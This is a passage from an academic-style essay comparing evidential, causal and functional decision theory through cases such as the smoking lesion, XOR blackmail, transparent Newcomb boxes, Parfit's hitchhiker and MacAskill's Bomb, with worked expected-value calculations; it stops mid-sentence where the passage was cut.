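An evidential agent can dismiss figures about smokers because they come from people who chose differently, and still accept the evidence that falling off cliffs is dangerous, even if everyone who fell was drunk. She can distinguish the two cases without mentioning causes. Among people who are alike in everything that brought them to the edge, those who fall die more often than those who don't, whereas smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers when both groups are alike in everything that led them to smoke or refrain. She needs detailed conditional credences to draw this distinction,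 and she cannot get them from a bare statistic about smokers.

### Robots that cannot inspect their own desires

Abram Demski agrees that the original problem is ill-posed. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, he constructs a replacement in which the evidential agent's credences are accurate even though everyone around her follows EDT. His agents are robots with two parts. One part holds the robot's beliefs about the world and has no information about its utilities. The other combines those beliefs with the utilities to score the options. The first part can't observe the second, so the robot never feels a "tickle" of desire and can learn what it wants only from what it does.

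Half the robots are smoke-lovers, which gain 10 from smoking. The others lose 1 if they smoke, because they have to obtain something to smoke. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and any robot that is destroyed loses 100. Each robot knows all this except which kind it is. The robots also occasionally choose each act at random, so every conditional probability is defined.

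The robots that dislike smoking smoke only when a random trial makes them. If the smoke-lovers all did the same, smoking would be no evidence of being a smoke-lover, and they would want to smoke. They can't all smoke either, because smoking would then be a sure sign of coming destruction. They smoke at an intermediate rate, where a smoke-lover values the two acts equally. Refraining is worth about −50 to it, since about half of the robots that refrain are smoke-lovers. Smoking is worth 10 − 100 × P(smoke-lover | smokes), which also equals −50 when that probability is 0.6. The smoke-lovers therefore smoke only one and a half times as often as the others, so if the random trials make 1% of the others smoke, 1.5% of the smoke-lovers do.

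A commenter on the post worked out the general case. The smoke-lovers remain this cautious until they make up 90% of all robots. If they make up 95%, about 53% of them smoke.

Almost every smoke-lover in Demski's original population gives up 10 units of value by not smoking, and the hunter destroys it anyway. Smoke-lovers that used causal or functional decision theory would smoke. Demski suggests a general explanation. EDT and CDT would agree for an ideal agent who could condition on every input to her decision, but a real agent often can't, and CDT corrects the resulting error by ignoring correlations that those inputs would have screened off. He doesn't claim to have proved this, and he admits that a robot unable to learn its own utilities is badly designed. The example may therefore be a reason to build better robots rather than to reject EDT.

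Another commenter replied with payoffs under which the same ignorance hurts a causal agent. The hunter still destroys all the smoke-lovers, but destruction no longer matters to them. A smoke-lover gains 10 by smoking if the hunter destroys it, and loses 90 if it survives, because smoking makes it ill afterwards. The other robots lose 100 by smoking. Refraining is worth 0 to everyone. A causal smoke-lover with a credence of 0.5 that it is a smoke-lover values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so it refrains. An evidential smoke-lover reasons that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke, so if it smokes, the hunter will destroy it, and smoking is worth 10.

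A third commenter defends the causal verdict by retelling the story with a magic sword. The sword helps good people do heroic things and torments evil people, and nobody knows which kind of person they are. Someone who thinks she is as likely to be evil as good seems wise to leave the sword alone. A human might feel warm at the thought of using it for good and conclude that she is good, but then she would have information that the robots lack. This is the tickle defence again, and here it would help a causal agent as much as an evidential one.

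In Yudkowsky and Soares's two-function model, a functional agent evaluates the sword in a third way. If she is good, she sets the output that a good person's desires produce. That output moves her body only if she is good, so "take the sword" adds 0.5 × 10 = 5 and exposes her to no risk. If she were evil, a different computation would control her body and would leave the sword alone. She therefore takes the sword without finding out that she is good. She agrees with the causal agent in Demski's case, but with the evidential agent here. Anyone who thinks she should be cautious because she doesn't know her own character will count this against FDT. Functional theorists can reply that caution would not protect her, because her decision to take the sword never puts it in an evil person's hand.

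The commenter who changed the payoffs attributes the problem to an error in the robots' arithmetic. A smoke-lover considers the possibility that it dislikes smoking, but still values smoking at +10 in that case. If the robots used the right utilities for each type, both types would calculate the same totals and make the same choice, so a robot's choice would not be evidence of its type. In Demski's original case, smoking would add 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5, and every robot would smoke. This change removes the misleading correlation, but it also stops a robot's actual desires from influencing what it does.

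### Murder Lesion

A hidden condition can also affect an act without affecting what the agent wants. *Cheating Death in Damascus* takes such a case from a 2012 paper by the philosopher James Joyce. An agent is aiming a gun at Alfred, a despot, and cares only about what is best for the country. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that steadies people's nerve but makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. The payoffs are:

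| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot | −30 | 10 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |

Among 1,000 people, 160 have the lesion and shoot, and 80 shoot without having it. The probability of the lesion given shooting is therefore 160/240, or 2/3. An evidential agent who knows only these figures values shooting at 2/3 × (−30) + 1/3 × 10, or about −16.7, so she abstains.

A causal agent starts with a credence of 0.2 that she has the lesion and values shooting at 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. As she becomes surer that she will shoot, she also becomes surer that she has the lesion, and the value she assigns to shooting falls. On Joyce's account, she settles at a credence of 0.25, where shooting and abstaining are both worth 0. Levinstein and Soares object that even if shooters almost always had the lesion, she would still shoot about a quarter of the time, for an average payoff of about −7.5.

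They can't apply FDT to the case as Joyce states it, because a lesion can't alter what a fixed function returns. If the lesion influences who shoots, it must sometimes override the function. In one way they describe this happening, some people are natural shooters and others are natural abstainers. With probability y, a person's nature determines her act automatically. Otherwise she does what FDT outputs. She is a natural shooter with probability x if she has the lesion, and a natural abstainer with probability x if she doesn't.

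The function's output then affects the agent's action only with probability 1 − y, and in this model that probability is the same with or without the lesion. Setting the output to "shoot" adds (1 − y) × 2 = 2 − 2y to the agent's expected payoff, so FDT recommends shooting. This gain shrinks as y grows, because people who act automatically do the same thing whatever the function returns.

The values x = 8/9 and y = 0.9 match Joyce's figures. If everyone whose reasoning is in control abstains, the proportion who shoot is xy = 0.8 among people with the lesion and (1 − x)y = 0.1 among the rest. Of 1,000 people, 100 are in control of their acts, and 20 of those have the lesion. If all 100 shot, the 80 hits would add 800 and the 20 misses would subtract 600. The gain of 200 is 0.2 for each of the 1,000 people, as given by the formula 2 − 2y.

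The figures cannot match, however, if everyone in control follows FDT and shoots. The two shooting rates would then add up to y + 2(1 − y) = 2 − y, which is at least 1, but Joyce's rates add up to 0.9. So Murder Lesion has the same weakness as the smoking lesion, because its statistics describe a population that does not follow the theory under test.

An evidential agent's choice depends on whether she knows that she is in control, meaning that her deliberation determines her act. If she knows this, her credence that she has the lesion stays at 0.2 given either act, because in this model people in control have the lesion as often as everyone else. Shooting is then worth 2 to her, so she shoots. If she is unsure whether she is in control, learning that she shot would mostly be evidence that she is a natural shooter, and natural shooters usually have the lesion, so she abstains. She would abstain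 whatever she expected her reasoning to conclude. Even if she were certain it would conclude "shoot", shooting would still be worth about −11.2.

So the evidential agent needs to know whether her thinking has any effect. She can infer that it does from the fact that she is deliberating if natural shooters fire without deliberating, but not if they deliberate just as she does and fire whatever they decide. She might still follow Spohn's advice to count only what she controls as an act. In Levinstein and Soares's model, *deciding* to shoot is no evidence about the lesion, and it raises her overall expected value from −4 to −3.8. Most of the −4 comes from natural shooters who miss. An evidential agent who evaluates decisions instead of bodily movements therefore shoots even when she is unsure of her control. She and the functional agent disagree again if the lesion also influences what people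 decide, for example by making bold arguments seem more convincing.

### Traits that consist in what one would decide

Psychopath Button is another much-discussed case, from the philosopher Andy Egan. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She thinks the world would be better without them, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press it, and she would much rather live in a world with psychopaths than die. An evidential agent refrains, because pressing would be strong evidence that she was about to kill herself.

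Levinstein and Soares say that a functional agent's answer depends on what psychopathy is. They prefer to think of it as a disposition to act in certain ways in certain circumstances. What an agent would do in those circumstances depends on her decision function, so whether she is a psychopath does too. If she sets the output to "press", she is a psychopath in that hypothetical and dies. So she refrains, even if everyone is born either a psychopath or not and nothing she does now can causally change which she is.

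They also mention a second way to model the case, in which psychopathy bypasses the agent's reasoning and partly controls her acts directly. The case then works like the murder lesion. Suppose 5% of people are psychopaths, and the payoffs are 10 for a non-psychopath who presses, −30 for a psychopath who presses and 0 for refraining. When her function is in control, pressing is worth 0.05 × (−30) + 0.95 × 10 = 8, so FDT now recommends pressing. An evidential agent who is unsure whether she is in control still refrains if nearly everyone who presses is a psychopath.

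For the functional agent, the right model depends on what the button responds to, which the word "psychopath" leaves open. If the button kills everyone who would press such a button, whether she dies depends directly on what her function returns. If it kills everyone with a certain gene, her decision does not affect whether she has the gene, and pressing is dangerous only if she already has it. A gene that shapes people's desires fits the smoking-lesion model, since it determines which computation they run but not what that computation returns.

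Many ordinary traits are harder to classify. Trustworthiness seems to consist partly in what a person would decide when someone relied on her, so it would plausibly be different if she reasoned her way to a different decision. But one decision is a small part of such a trait. Someone who would keep every promise except this one is still trustworthy by most standards, and an observer judging her general character might reach the same conclusion either way. Levinstein and Soares's treatment of Psychopath Button works best because pressing the button is so extreme that being willing to do it once may be enough to make someone a psychopath. For milder traits, a functional agent has to judge how much of the trait depends on her current decision, while an evidential agent has to judge how much she would learn from that decision about whether she has the trait.

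## Does full self-knowledge protect an evidential agent from blackmail?

An evidential agent who knows her own desires can choose correctly in the smoking lesion problem, but Soares and Fallenstein designed a case that such self-knowledge is not supposed to solve. Her choice in this case is evidence about a disaster because of a letter she has received, not because of a hidden trait. Yudkowsky and Soares retell it as *XOR blackmail*, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

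### The termite letter

An agent hears a rumour that termites have infested her house. She thinks there is a 1% chance that it is true, in which case the damage will cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts what she would do if she received a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends the letter in exactly two situations: there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not pay. The letter explains all this without telling her which situation she is in. Assume for now that the predictor is never wrong, and suppose that she receives the letter.

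An evidential agent conditions on everything she knows, including that the letter arrived. If she received the letter and pays, there are no termites, so V(pay) = −$1,000. If she received the letter and refuses, there are termites, so V(refuse) = −$1,000,000. She pays because V(pay) is higher.

Her payment does not affect the termites, just as refraining from smoking does not affect the lesion. In the smoking case, however, the correlation existed before the agent learned anything. Here, whether she would pay is no evidence about termites until the letter comes. The letter creates the correlation because its arrival depends on both. Similarly, suppose someone tosses two coins in separate rooms and truthfully reports that exactly one landed heads. Anyone who then sees heads in one room knows that the other coin landed tails, although neither coin affected the other.

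### What she would have to know about herself

The tickle defence relies on a desire that links the act to its hidden cause, but termites don't affect what she wants. She may know that she wants to keep her money and her house, but the letter still makes refusing a sign of termites. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the defence doesn't help her, even if she has perfect self-knowledge.

Knowing what she will do doesn't help either. A more moderate credence about her own act would have solved the cosmic ray problem for her, but here refusing would mean there are termites, no matter how likely she thinks she is to pay. The only exception is an agent who assigns paying a probability of exactly zero, and so leaves it out of the comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares, following James Joyce, object that a theory can't be the right account of rational choice if someone else has to identify the best act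 and convince the agent in advance that she will take it.

They also say that ratifiability can't save her, but whether it can depends on what the predictor forecasts. Suppose the forecast is about what she finally does, including any slip in carrying out her decision. If she has decided to pay, withholding the money at the last moment would still show that she has termites, so she has no reason to change her mind. Only paying is ratifiable. Suppose instead that the forecast is about her final decision. If she has decided to pay, she knows that the house is sound, and if she has decided to refuse, she knows that she has termites. Either way, keeping the money is $1,000 better than paying, so only refusing is ratifiable and Jeffrey's rule would protect her from the blackmailer.

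The tickle defence can protect the agent in a similar way. If the predictor relied only on an inclination that she can feel, she can work out the forecast, infer from the letter whether she has termites, and keep her $1,000 either way. So self-knowledge protects her if it lets her work out the forecast before she chooses. It can't do that if the predictor followed her deliberation to its end, because nothing she can observe in advance settles how it will end.

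### The same number of infested houses

Imagine 100,000 homeowners who would pay on receiving the letter and 100,000 who would refuse, all with a 1% chance of termites.

| | Would pay | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Infested houses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Letters to infested houses | 0 | 1,000 |
| Letters to sound houses | 99,000 | 0 |
| Average loss | $10,990 | $10,000 |

Both groups lose an average of $10,000 to termites, and the payers lose an average of another $990 (0.99 × $1,000) to the blackmailer. Their willingness to pay affects who gets a letter but not who has termites.

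The gap is far wider with the original numbers from Soares and Fallenstein. Their agent is an AI system that trades stocks and assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The blackmailer demands $100 million. A system that pays loses $100.2 million on average, and one that refuses loses $0.6 million. Usually there is no scandal, and then the blackmailer contacts only a system that would pay.

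### A predictor who makes mistakes

The argument doesn't need an infallible predictor. Suppose the termite predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever way the agent would choose, and sends the letter according to the forecast. An agent who would pay gets a letter about termites she really has only if the predictor wrongly expected her to refuse, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. She gets a letter at a sound house with a probability of 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. If she would refuse, the two probabilities are 0.01 × 0.99 and 0.99 × 0.01, which are equal. Therefore

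P(termites | letter, pays) = 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9801) ≈ 0.0001

P(termites | letter, refuses) = 0.0099 / (0.0099 + 0.0099) = 0.5

Paying is now worth about −$1,100 and refusing −$500,000, so an evidential agent still pays. Over their whole lives, payers still lose more on average, about $10,980 compared with $10,000 for refusers.

Her credence that she will pay cancels out of these formulas. With a 1% chance of termites, an evidential agent pays even a weak predictor, as long as its accuracy is above about 51.3%. These figures assume that her own choice is her only clue to the forecast.

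### Two ways to refuse

An agent who follows causal decision theory also updates on the letter and ends up with some credence r in termites. Paying is worth −$1,000,000 × r − $1,000 and refusing is worth −$1,000,000 × r, so she refuses whatever r is.

An agent who follows functional decision theory intervenes on what her decision function outputs when she receives the letter. That output affects whether the letter arrives but not whether she has termites, so the probability of termites stays at 1% in both hypotheticals. If she sets the output to "pay", the letter comes only when the house is sound, and F(pay) = −$10,990. If she sets it to "refuse", F(refuse) = −$10,000. The equations in *Cheating Death in Damascus* would make F(pay) −$11,000, because they subtract the $1,000 payment even when she has termites and the predictor sends nothing, but she refuses with either figure.

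Once the letter has arrived, both agents know that they will refuse and infer that they have termites. They differ over what would have happened if they had paid. The causal agent holds the letter and the termites fixed, so she imagines that the predictor would have been wrong and she would have lost another $1,000. The functional agent imagines that the predictor would have foreseen her payment and sent no letter, but that she would still have had termites. Yudkowsky and Soares find the causal agent's answer odd because she knows that the predictor doesn't make mistakes. They see the same flaw behind two-boxing, though here it loses her no money.

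### Choosing before the letter arrives

Unlike the evidential agent, the functional agent intervenes instead of conditioning, and she doesn't first update her credence in termites on the letter. Either difference might explain why she refuses to pay.

Suppose an evidential agent commits, before any letter arrives, to either paying or refusing if one comes. Neither policy is evidence about termites, so the chance of termites is 1% given either one. Paying has an expected value of −$10,990 and refusing has an expected value of −$10,000, so she commits to refusing. She reaches this choice by conditioning on each policy, without using interventions or dependence relations.

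The table shows all four combinations with an infallible predictor. In the bottom row, the agent who updates first is the causal agent described above, and the one who doesn't is the functional agent.

| | After updating on the letter | Before updating |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Pay −$1,000, refuse −$1,000,000: **pays** | Pay −$10,990, refuse −$10,000: **refuses** |
| Intervene | Refusing is $1,000 better whatever r is: **refuses** | Pay −$10,990, refuse −$10,000: **refuses** |

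A causal agent who adopts her policy before the predictor makes the forecast also gets the figures in the bottom right cell, because her policy then causes the forecast. If the forecast already exists, planning to refuse still saves her $1,000 whenever a letter is coming.

Only an agent who updates on the letter before conditioning on her choice ever pays. Levinstein and Soares think that cases like this one show EDT to be "fatally flawed", and they blame it for treating every correlation as a reason to act. They can point out that the causal agent updates on the letter and keeps her money. An evidentialist can reply that the agent in the top right cell conditions on her choice and also keeps her money. Either change is enough to stop the payment, but that doesn't show that the other is unnecessary or wrong. XOR blackmail is therefore evidence against combining updating with conditioning,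 but it gives little reason to give up one rather than the other.

Other cases more clearly separate problems with conditioning on one's choice from problems with updating on observations. The seasonal wind that brings people and Death to the same place correlates the agent's choice with Death's location before she observes anything, so an evidential agent still climbs Olympus if she chooses her policy in advance. If that is a mistake, it comes from conditioning on her choice. Updating faces a separate challenge when a blackmailer's threat depends on the forecast of the agent's response, because causal agents also pay in that case.

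Evaluating whole policies is not enough either. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) find two ways to extend EDT to agents who make a series of choices. An agent can condition on her next act alone, or on everything she would do from now on. Causal decision theory has only one extension, since an intervention on a later act gives the agent no evidence about earlier events.

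Everitt and colleagues' example is an imaginary parasite that attracts its hosts to cats and has unpleasant side effects. The agent can pay a doctor to test for it and remove it, and she may later meet a kitten. If she conditions on her whole future policy, a policy of not stroking kittens is evidence that she is healthy, so she skips the doctor. If she conditions only on her next act, she goes to the doctor. Evaluating policies makes her more inclined to act on good news here because her policy is evidence about the parasite, whereas in the termite case it is no evidence about the house. Both of their evidential agents also update on what they have seen, so both would pay once they had the letter. The agent in the top right cell refuses because she evaluates her policy without updating on the letter's arrival.

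### Could she be part of the forecast?

A predictor might forecast her choice by simulating her as she reads the letter. She might then be the simulation, like the participant in Neal's version of Newcomb's problem. Treutlein (2017) argues in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* that this uncertainty makes her reasoning "more updateless", because she no longer knows her exact position in the story.

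How much this helps an evidential agent depends on what she infers from having a letter. The simulated reader always sees a letter, whereas the real reader sees one only if the predictor sends it. Suppose both readers want the real agent to keep her money. If she infers only that *somebody* in her position is reading a letter, she has learned nothing, since the simulation reads one either way. Her credence in termites stays at 1% whether she pays or refuses, so she refuses.

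But some philosophers accept the Self-Indication Assumption, which says she should also give more weight to possibilities in which more observers share her position. If she pays, there are two readers if the house is sound and one if it is infested, so her credence in termites falls to 0.01 / (0.01 + 2 × 0.99), or about 0.005. If she refuses, there are two readers if the house is infested and one if it is sound, so her credence rises to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.99), or about 0.02. That difference is worth nearly $15,000 to her, so she pays after all. Being unsure whether she is simulated therefore protects her only if she also rejects the Self-Indication Assumption.

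### The case for paying

An evidentialist can defend paying on the grounds that the agent knows she has received the letter, whereas the average losses of $10,990 and $10,000 include cases in which no letter came. Among people who have received the letter, everyone who pays loses $1,000 and everyone who refuses loses $1,000,000. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) rejects EDT but explains this reasoning fairly. To judge how well she would do by paying, the agent should consider only the possibilities in which she pays, and in those the house is sound.

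An evidential agent who pays needn't claim that her payment gets rid of termites, just as a one-boxer needn't claim that her choice fills the box. Anyone who takes one box only because one-boxers get rich has some difficulty dismissing the fact that, among people who read the letter, those who pay end up richer. Functional theorists avoid this difficulty because they take one box for a different reason.

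Comparing only letter-readers is a weak guide, though, because whether a homeowner gets a letter depends partly on whether she pays. Refusers who get letters do badly because the predictor writes only to refusers with termites. The comparison therefore leaves out the 99,000 refusers with sound houses, as well as the 1,000 payers with termites. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers do better on average among everyone who plays, and the agent makes no later observation that narrows the comparison to some of the players. In XOR blackmail, the agent gets opposite answers depending on whether she compares all homeowners or only those with letters.

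Isaacs and Levinstein press this point with a case that has no predictor. A prisoner's captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. Over two rounds, he sees a light that is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and with 10% probability if it landed heads. Otherwise it is green. Whenever it is red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too. His captors then erase his memory, and he is certain that he decides the same way each time. He now sees a red light.

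If he is someone who refuses, his credence in torture is 0.9. If he is someone who pays, he may have rigged the red light himself, so it is weaker evidence of tails. His credence is then about 0.867 in a version where the brightness of the light differs between rounds, which avoids disputes about repeated experiences. An evidential agent who cares enough about avoiding torture therefore pays, although payers face torture exactly as often as everyone else. Paying only makes the red light more frequent and each appearance weaker evidence of torture.

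Isaacs and Levinstein think this case is stronger evidence against EDT than XOR blackmail, because the prisoner only has to predict himself and because he pays to tamper with his own evidence. They note that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly change the verdict, but they distrust such requirements. The case has the same limitation as the termite letter, in that the agent pays only because he conditions after updating. If the prisoner chose a policy before the first light, his credence in tails would be 0.5 under either policy, and he would keep his dollar.

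*In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a forum post, defends the evidentialist who wants to keep updating. It argues that a loss which is certain from some earlier point of view is irrelevant to an agent who never occupied that point of view. It adds that she may still have reason to bind herself from now on, using the credences she has at the time. In the termite case, the verdict then depends on when she learns of the scheme. If she learns of it before any letter arrives, EDT tells her to commit to refusing, and she would pay up to $990 to make the commitment binding. If she first learns of it by opening the letter, she had no earlier chance to commit, and she pays the blackmailer.

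## Should an agent act on what she sees or as she would have committed to act?

An agent who receives the termite letter can keep her money either by treating her choice as an intervention or by choosing as she would have before reading the letter, so we can't use that case to tell whether updating is a mistake. A better test is a case in which a predictor forecasts how the agent would respond to what she might see and uses that forecast to decide what to show her. Causal and evidential agents both update on what they see and make the same choice. Functional agents choose differently, and critics of functional decision theory consider some of those choices absurd.

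### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares take this version of Newcomb's problem from Gary Drescher's 2006 book. Both boxes are transparent, and the first contains $1,000. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the second box if it predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Otherwise, it left the second box empty. Its predictions are right 99% of the time. The agent sees that the second box contains the $1,000,000.

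An evidential agent who sees that the second box is full conditions on that fact. Taking it alone is then worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,000, so she takes both, as does a causal agent. The predictor can foresee this, so agents of either kind nearly always find the second box empty.

A functional agent doesn't condition on the full box. Seeing it only tells her to set her output for a full box and not her output for an empty one. In her graph, the prediction determines which sight she gets and therefore which output moves her body. Let q be her credence that she would take both boxes on seeing the second one empty. If she sets the output for a full box to "one box", then 99% of the time the box is full and she gets the million. The other 1% of the time it is empty, and her other output takes over. Therefore

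F(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

F(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

Whatever q is, taking one box is better by at least $979,010. (Yudkowsky and Soares print a formula for this case with the full box as a condition, but their calculation leaves it out. It has to, because conditioning on the full box would bring back the causal agent's figures and she would take both.)

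As in the original problem, the agent can believe that the second box is full and still evaluate two-boxing using a hypothetical in which it is probably empty. Yudkowsky and Soares compare hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper, which don't have to match her beliefs. She still responds to evidence, since she would take both boxes if she saw that the second was empty.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Yudkowsky and Soares defend leaving $1,000 in plain view, strange as it looks, by arguing that many people already accept the same reasoning in a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once she is safe in the city, should she pay?

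Causal and evidential agents keep the money, because paying can't make them any safer. If they know this about themselves in the desert, they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there. A functional agent pays. The payoffs match those of the transparent boxes exactly if the agent takes the $1,000 whenever the second box is empty:

| Transparent boxes | Hitchhiker | Shortfall from the best result |
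|---|---|---|
| Box full, takes both | Rescued, does not pay | $0 |
| Box full, takes one | Rescued, pays | $1,000 |
| Box empty, takes the $1,000 | Left in the desert | $1,000,000 |

For the functional agent, F(pay) = 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990, and F(refuse) = 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000. Paying is better by $979,010, the same difference as for the boxes when q is 1.

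Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people judge the two cases differently because one story makes death in the desert vivid and the other makes the money left behind vivid. They also mention that refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life. This second explanation weakens their comparison, because a person who pays out of gratitude or because she promised has a reason that the payoff table leaves out, and she has no such reason to leave money in a box. The match between the cases does show that an agent who cares only about survival and money should treat them alike, but not whether she should give up the money in both or in neither.

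### What she would have committed to

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that causal and evidential agents would commit to one-boxing if they had advance notice. Suppose that, before the forecast, such an agent can buy a device that stops her from taking the $1,000 when the second box is full. She expects $11,000 without it and $990,010 with it, so she would pay up to $979,010. A functional agent would pay nothing, since she already behaves that way. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if it is rational to commit to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had committed. They think a good theory shouldn't leave an agent dependent on real commitments, which take foresight and often cost money.

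As in the original problem, a causal agent wants the device only before the forecast. An evidential agent would still buy it after the forecast if she hadn't yet looked in the box, because having the device would be evidence that the box was full. Neither wants it once she has seen the million. If a causal agent could rewrite her own decision procedure, she would stop using CDT for forecasts still to be made and keep using it for those already made. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT, because they reserve the word "rational" for procedures that the correct theory would endorse.

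Causal theorists can accept the claims about the device but still reject the inference. Buying it causes the box to be filled, whereas leaving the $1,000 behind after seeing a full box only loses $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that a rational agent may therefore bind herself against a choice that will be rational when the time comes. MacAskill makes a similar distinction in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, where he proposes assessing acts, characters and rules separately, each by its own consequences. He thus sees no contradiction in saying that the hitchhiker may be right to become someone who pays, even though paying is the wrong act.

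His position is consistent but uncomfortable, because the agent in the desert has to hope that she will act irrationally in the city, and her life depends on convincing the driver that she will. Anyone who expects good advice to stay good over time therefore has a reason to take the precommitment argument seriously. Someone who doesn't can reply that the agent made no commitment and is now free to keep $1,000 or give it away.

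### Paying not to look

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an evidential agent would pay *not* to see the contents of the second box. With a blindfold on, she faces the original Newcomb's problem, takes one box and expects $990,000. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and the predictor will have foreseen it, so she expects $11,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. Economists, by contrast, usually assume that free information can't make a fully rational agent expect to do worse, since she could always disregard it.

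Being able to see the boxes is worth $10 to a functional agent. She would leave the $1,000 next to a full box with or without a blindfold, but if she can see, she also gets to take the $1,000 on the 1% of occasions when the second box is empty.

These figures assume that the predictor forecasts what the agent will do while blindfolded. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the problem, the predictor forecasts what she *would* do on seeing two full boxes, and a blindfold does not change that. An evidential agent who knows that she would take both then expects an empty box whether or not she looks, so the blindfold is worthless to her. The argument does not count against CDT in either version, because a causal agent takes both boxes with or without the blindfold.

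An evidentialist might reply that avoiding information is sometimes sensible. If robbers threaten only people who know the combination of a safe, a bank clerk has good reason not to learn it. But knowing the combination endangers the clerk however she would use it. The evidential agent does worse only because of how she would respond to a full box, and her response is up to her. She pays to avoid information because she expects to use it in a way she would now prefer not to. Like the argument from commitment, this is a complaint about agents whose later choices differ from their plans.

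### Mechanical blackmail

In *mechanical blackmail*, which Yudkowsky and Soares adapt from Soares and Fallenstein, paying prevents the harm, whereas the termite blackmailer had no power over the termites. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both herself and the agent, and publishing it would cost each of them $1,000,000. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program herself once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent would pay. The agent receives a letter saying that the program has started.

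Paying the blackmailer costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so causal and evidential agents both pay. Blackmailers can predict this and will target them. Both agents would pay beforehand for a way to bind themselves to refuse.

For a functional agent, setting her output on receiving the letter to "refuse" also changes whether the letter comes. Let e be the chance that the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from someone who would refuse, and suppose that she always blackmails those who would pay. Then

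F(pay) = −$1,000

F(refuse) = −$1,000,000 × e

The functional agent refuses if the error rate e is below 0.1%. At 0.09%, refusing costs her $900 on average, so she refuses even after she has received the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that she is about to lose $1,000,000. At 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, so she would pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.011% for the rate at which she pays, but refusing would then cost only $110, so they must mean 0.11%.) She doesn't wish she could follow CDT just this once, because in her hypotheticals an agent who would make that exception is worth blackmailing.

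In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz calls this advice "insane". In his version of the case, the agent can pay a blackmailer $1, once, to keep secret an indiscretion that would ruin her. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible. The agent is also certain that she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anybody. Schwarz thinks that of course she should pay. He writes that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table", so he considers it irrelevant that a person who refuses would probably have escaped blackmail.

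When the blackmailer demands only $1, FDT's advice to refuse is harder to accept, but FDT also gives that advice in fewer cases. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a functional agent refuses to pay only when the blackmailer errs less than once in a million times. If the blackmailer predicts very well but errs more often than that, she pays like everyone else.

Schwarz also finds it odd that a functional agent can judge an act entirely by a situation in which she doesn't perform it. If the blackmailer never errs, she evaluates refusing by imagining that no letter comes, which leaves her nothing to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that she is evaluating an output of her function, which exists even if it is never used. That answer removes the contradiction, but it also confirms that she is not comparing paying her dollar with keeping it. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove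 its verdict from neutral premises.

### The box with the bomb

In MacAskill's *Bomb*, the case with the highest stakes, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put a bomb in Left only if the simulation chose Right. The predictor fails once in a trillion trillion cases. According to a note, it forecast "Right" and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life ahead of her, and knows that no one's forecast of her actions will ever matter again.

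Causal and evidential agents take Right and pay the $100, while a functional agent takes Left. Suppose avoiding the fire is worth B dollars to her. If her output on seeing the bomb is "Right", she almost certainly sees it and pays, so F(Right) is about −$100. If her output is "Left", the bomb is there only when the predictor fails, so F(Left) = −10⁻²⁴ × B. Left scores higher unless B exceeds $10²⁶. *The Omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate #1*, in which the blogger Heighn defends FDT against the blogger omnizoid, gives the same threshold, $100 trillion trillion. Someone who would pay $10 billion to avoid burning should pay at most a hundred-trillionth of a dollar to remove a risk this small.

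MacAskill replies that no calculation of risk is needed, because the agent can see the bomb. He proposes a principle, *Guaranteed Payoffs*, under which an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would bring her should take the act that brings her the most. The principle doesn't mention causes or correlations and seems about as safe as any principle of choice could be, but a functional agent violates it. Someone might object that nobody should be completely certain of anything she observes. MacAskill answers that an agent arguably has full credence in whatever counts as her evidence, and that a similar principle could cover near-certainty.

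*Bomb* has the same structure as mechanical blackmail, with the bomb as the threat, $100 as the payment and a much smaller error rate. Guaranteed Payoffs also settles all the earlier cases against FDT, including the hitchhiker's. Anyone who thinks that a purely self-interested hitchhiker should pay the driver has already given the principle up. But the cases differ in how often a functional agent sees the thing in question, and in what her choice costs her when she does:

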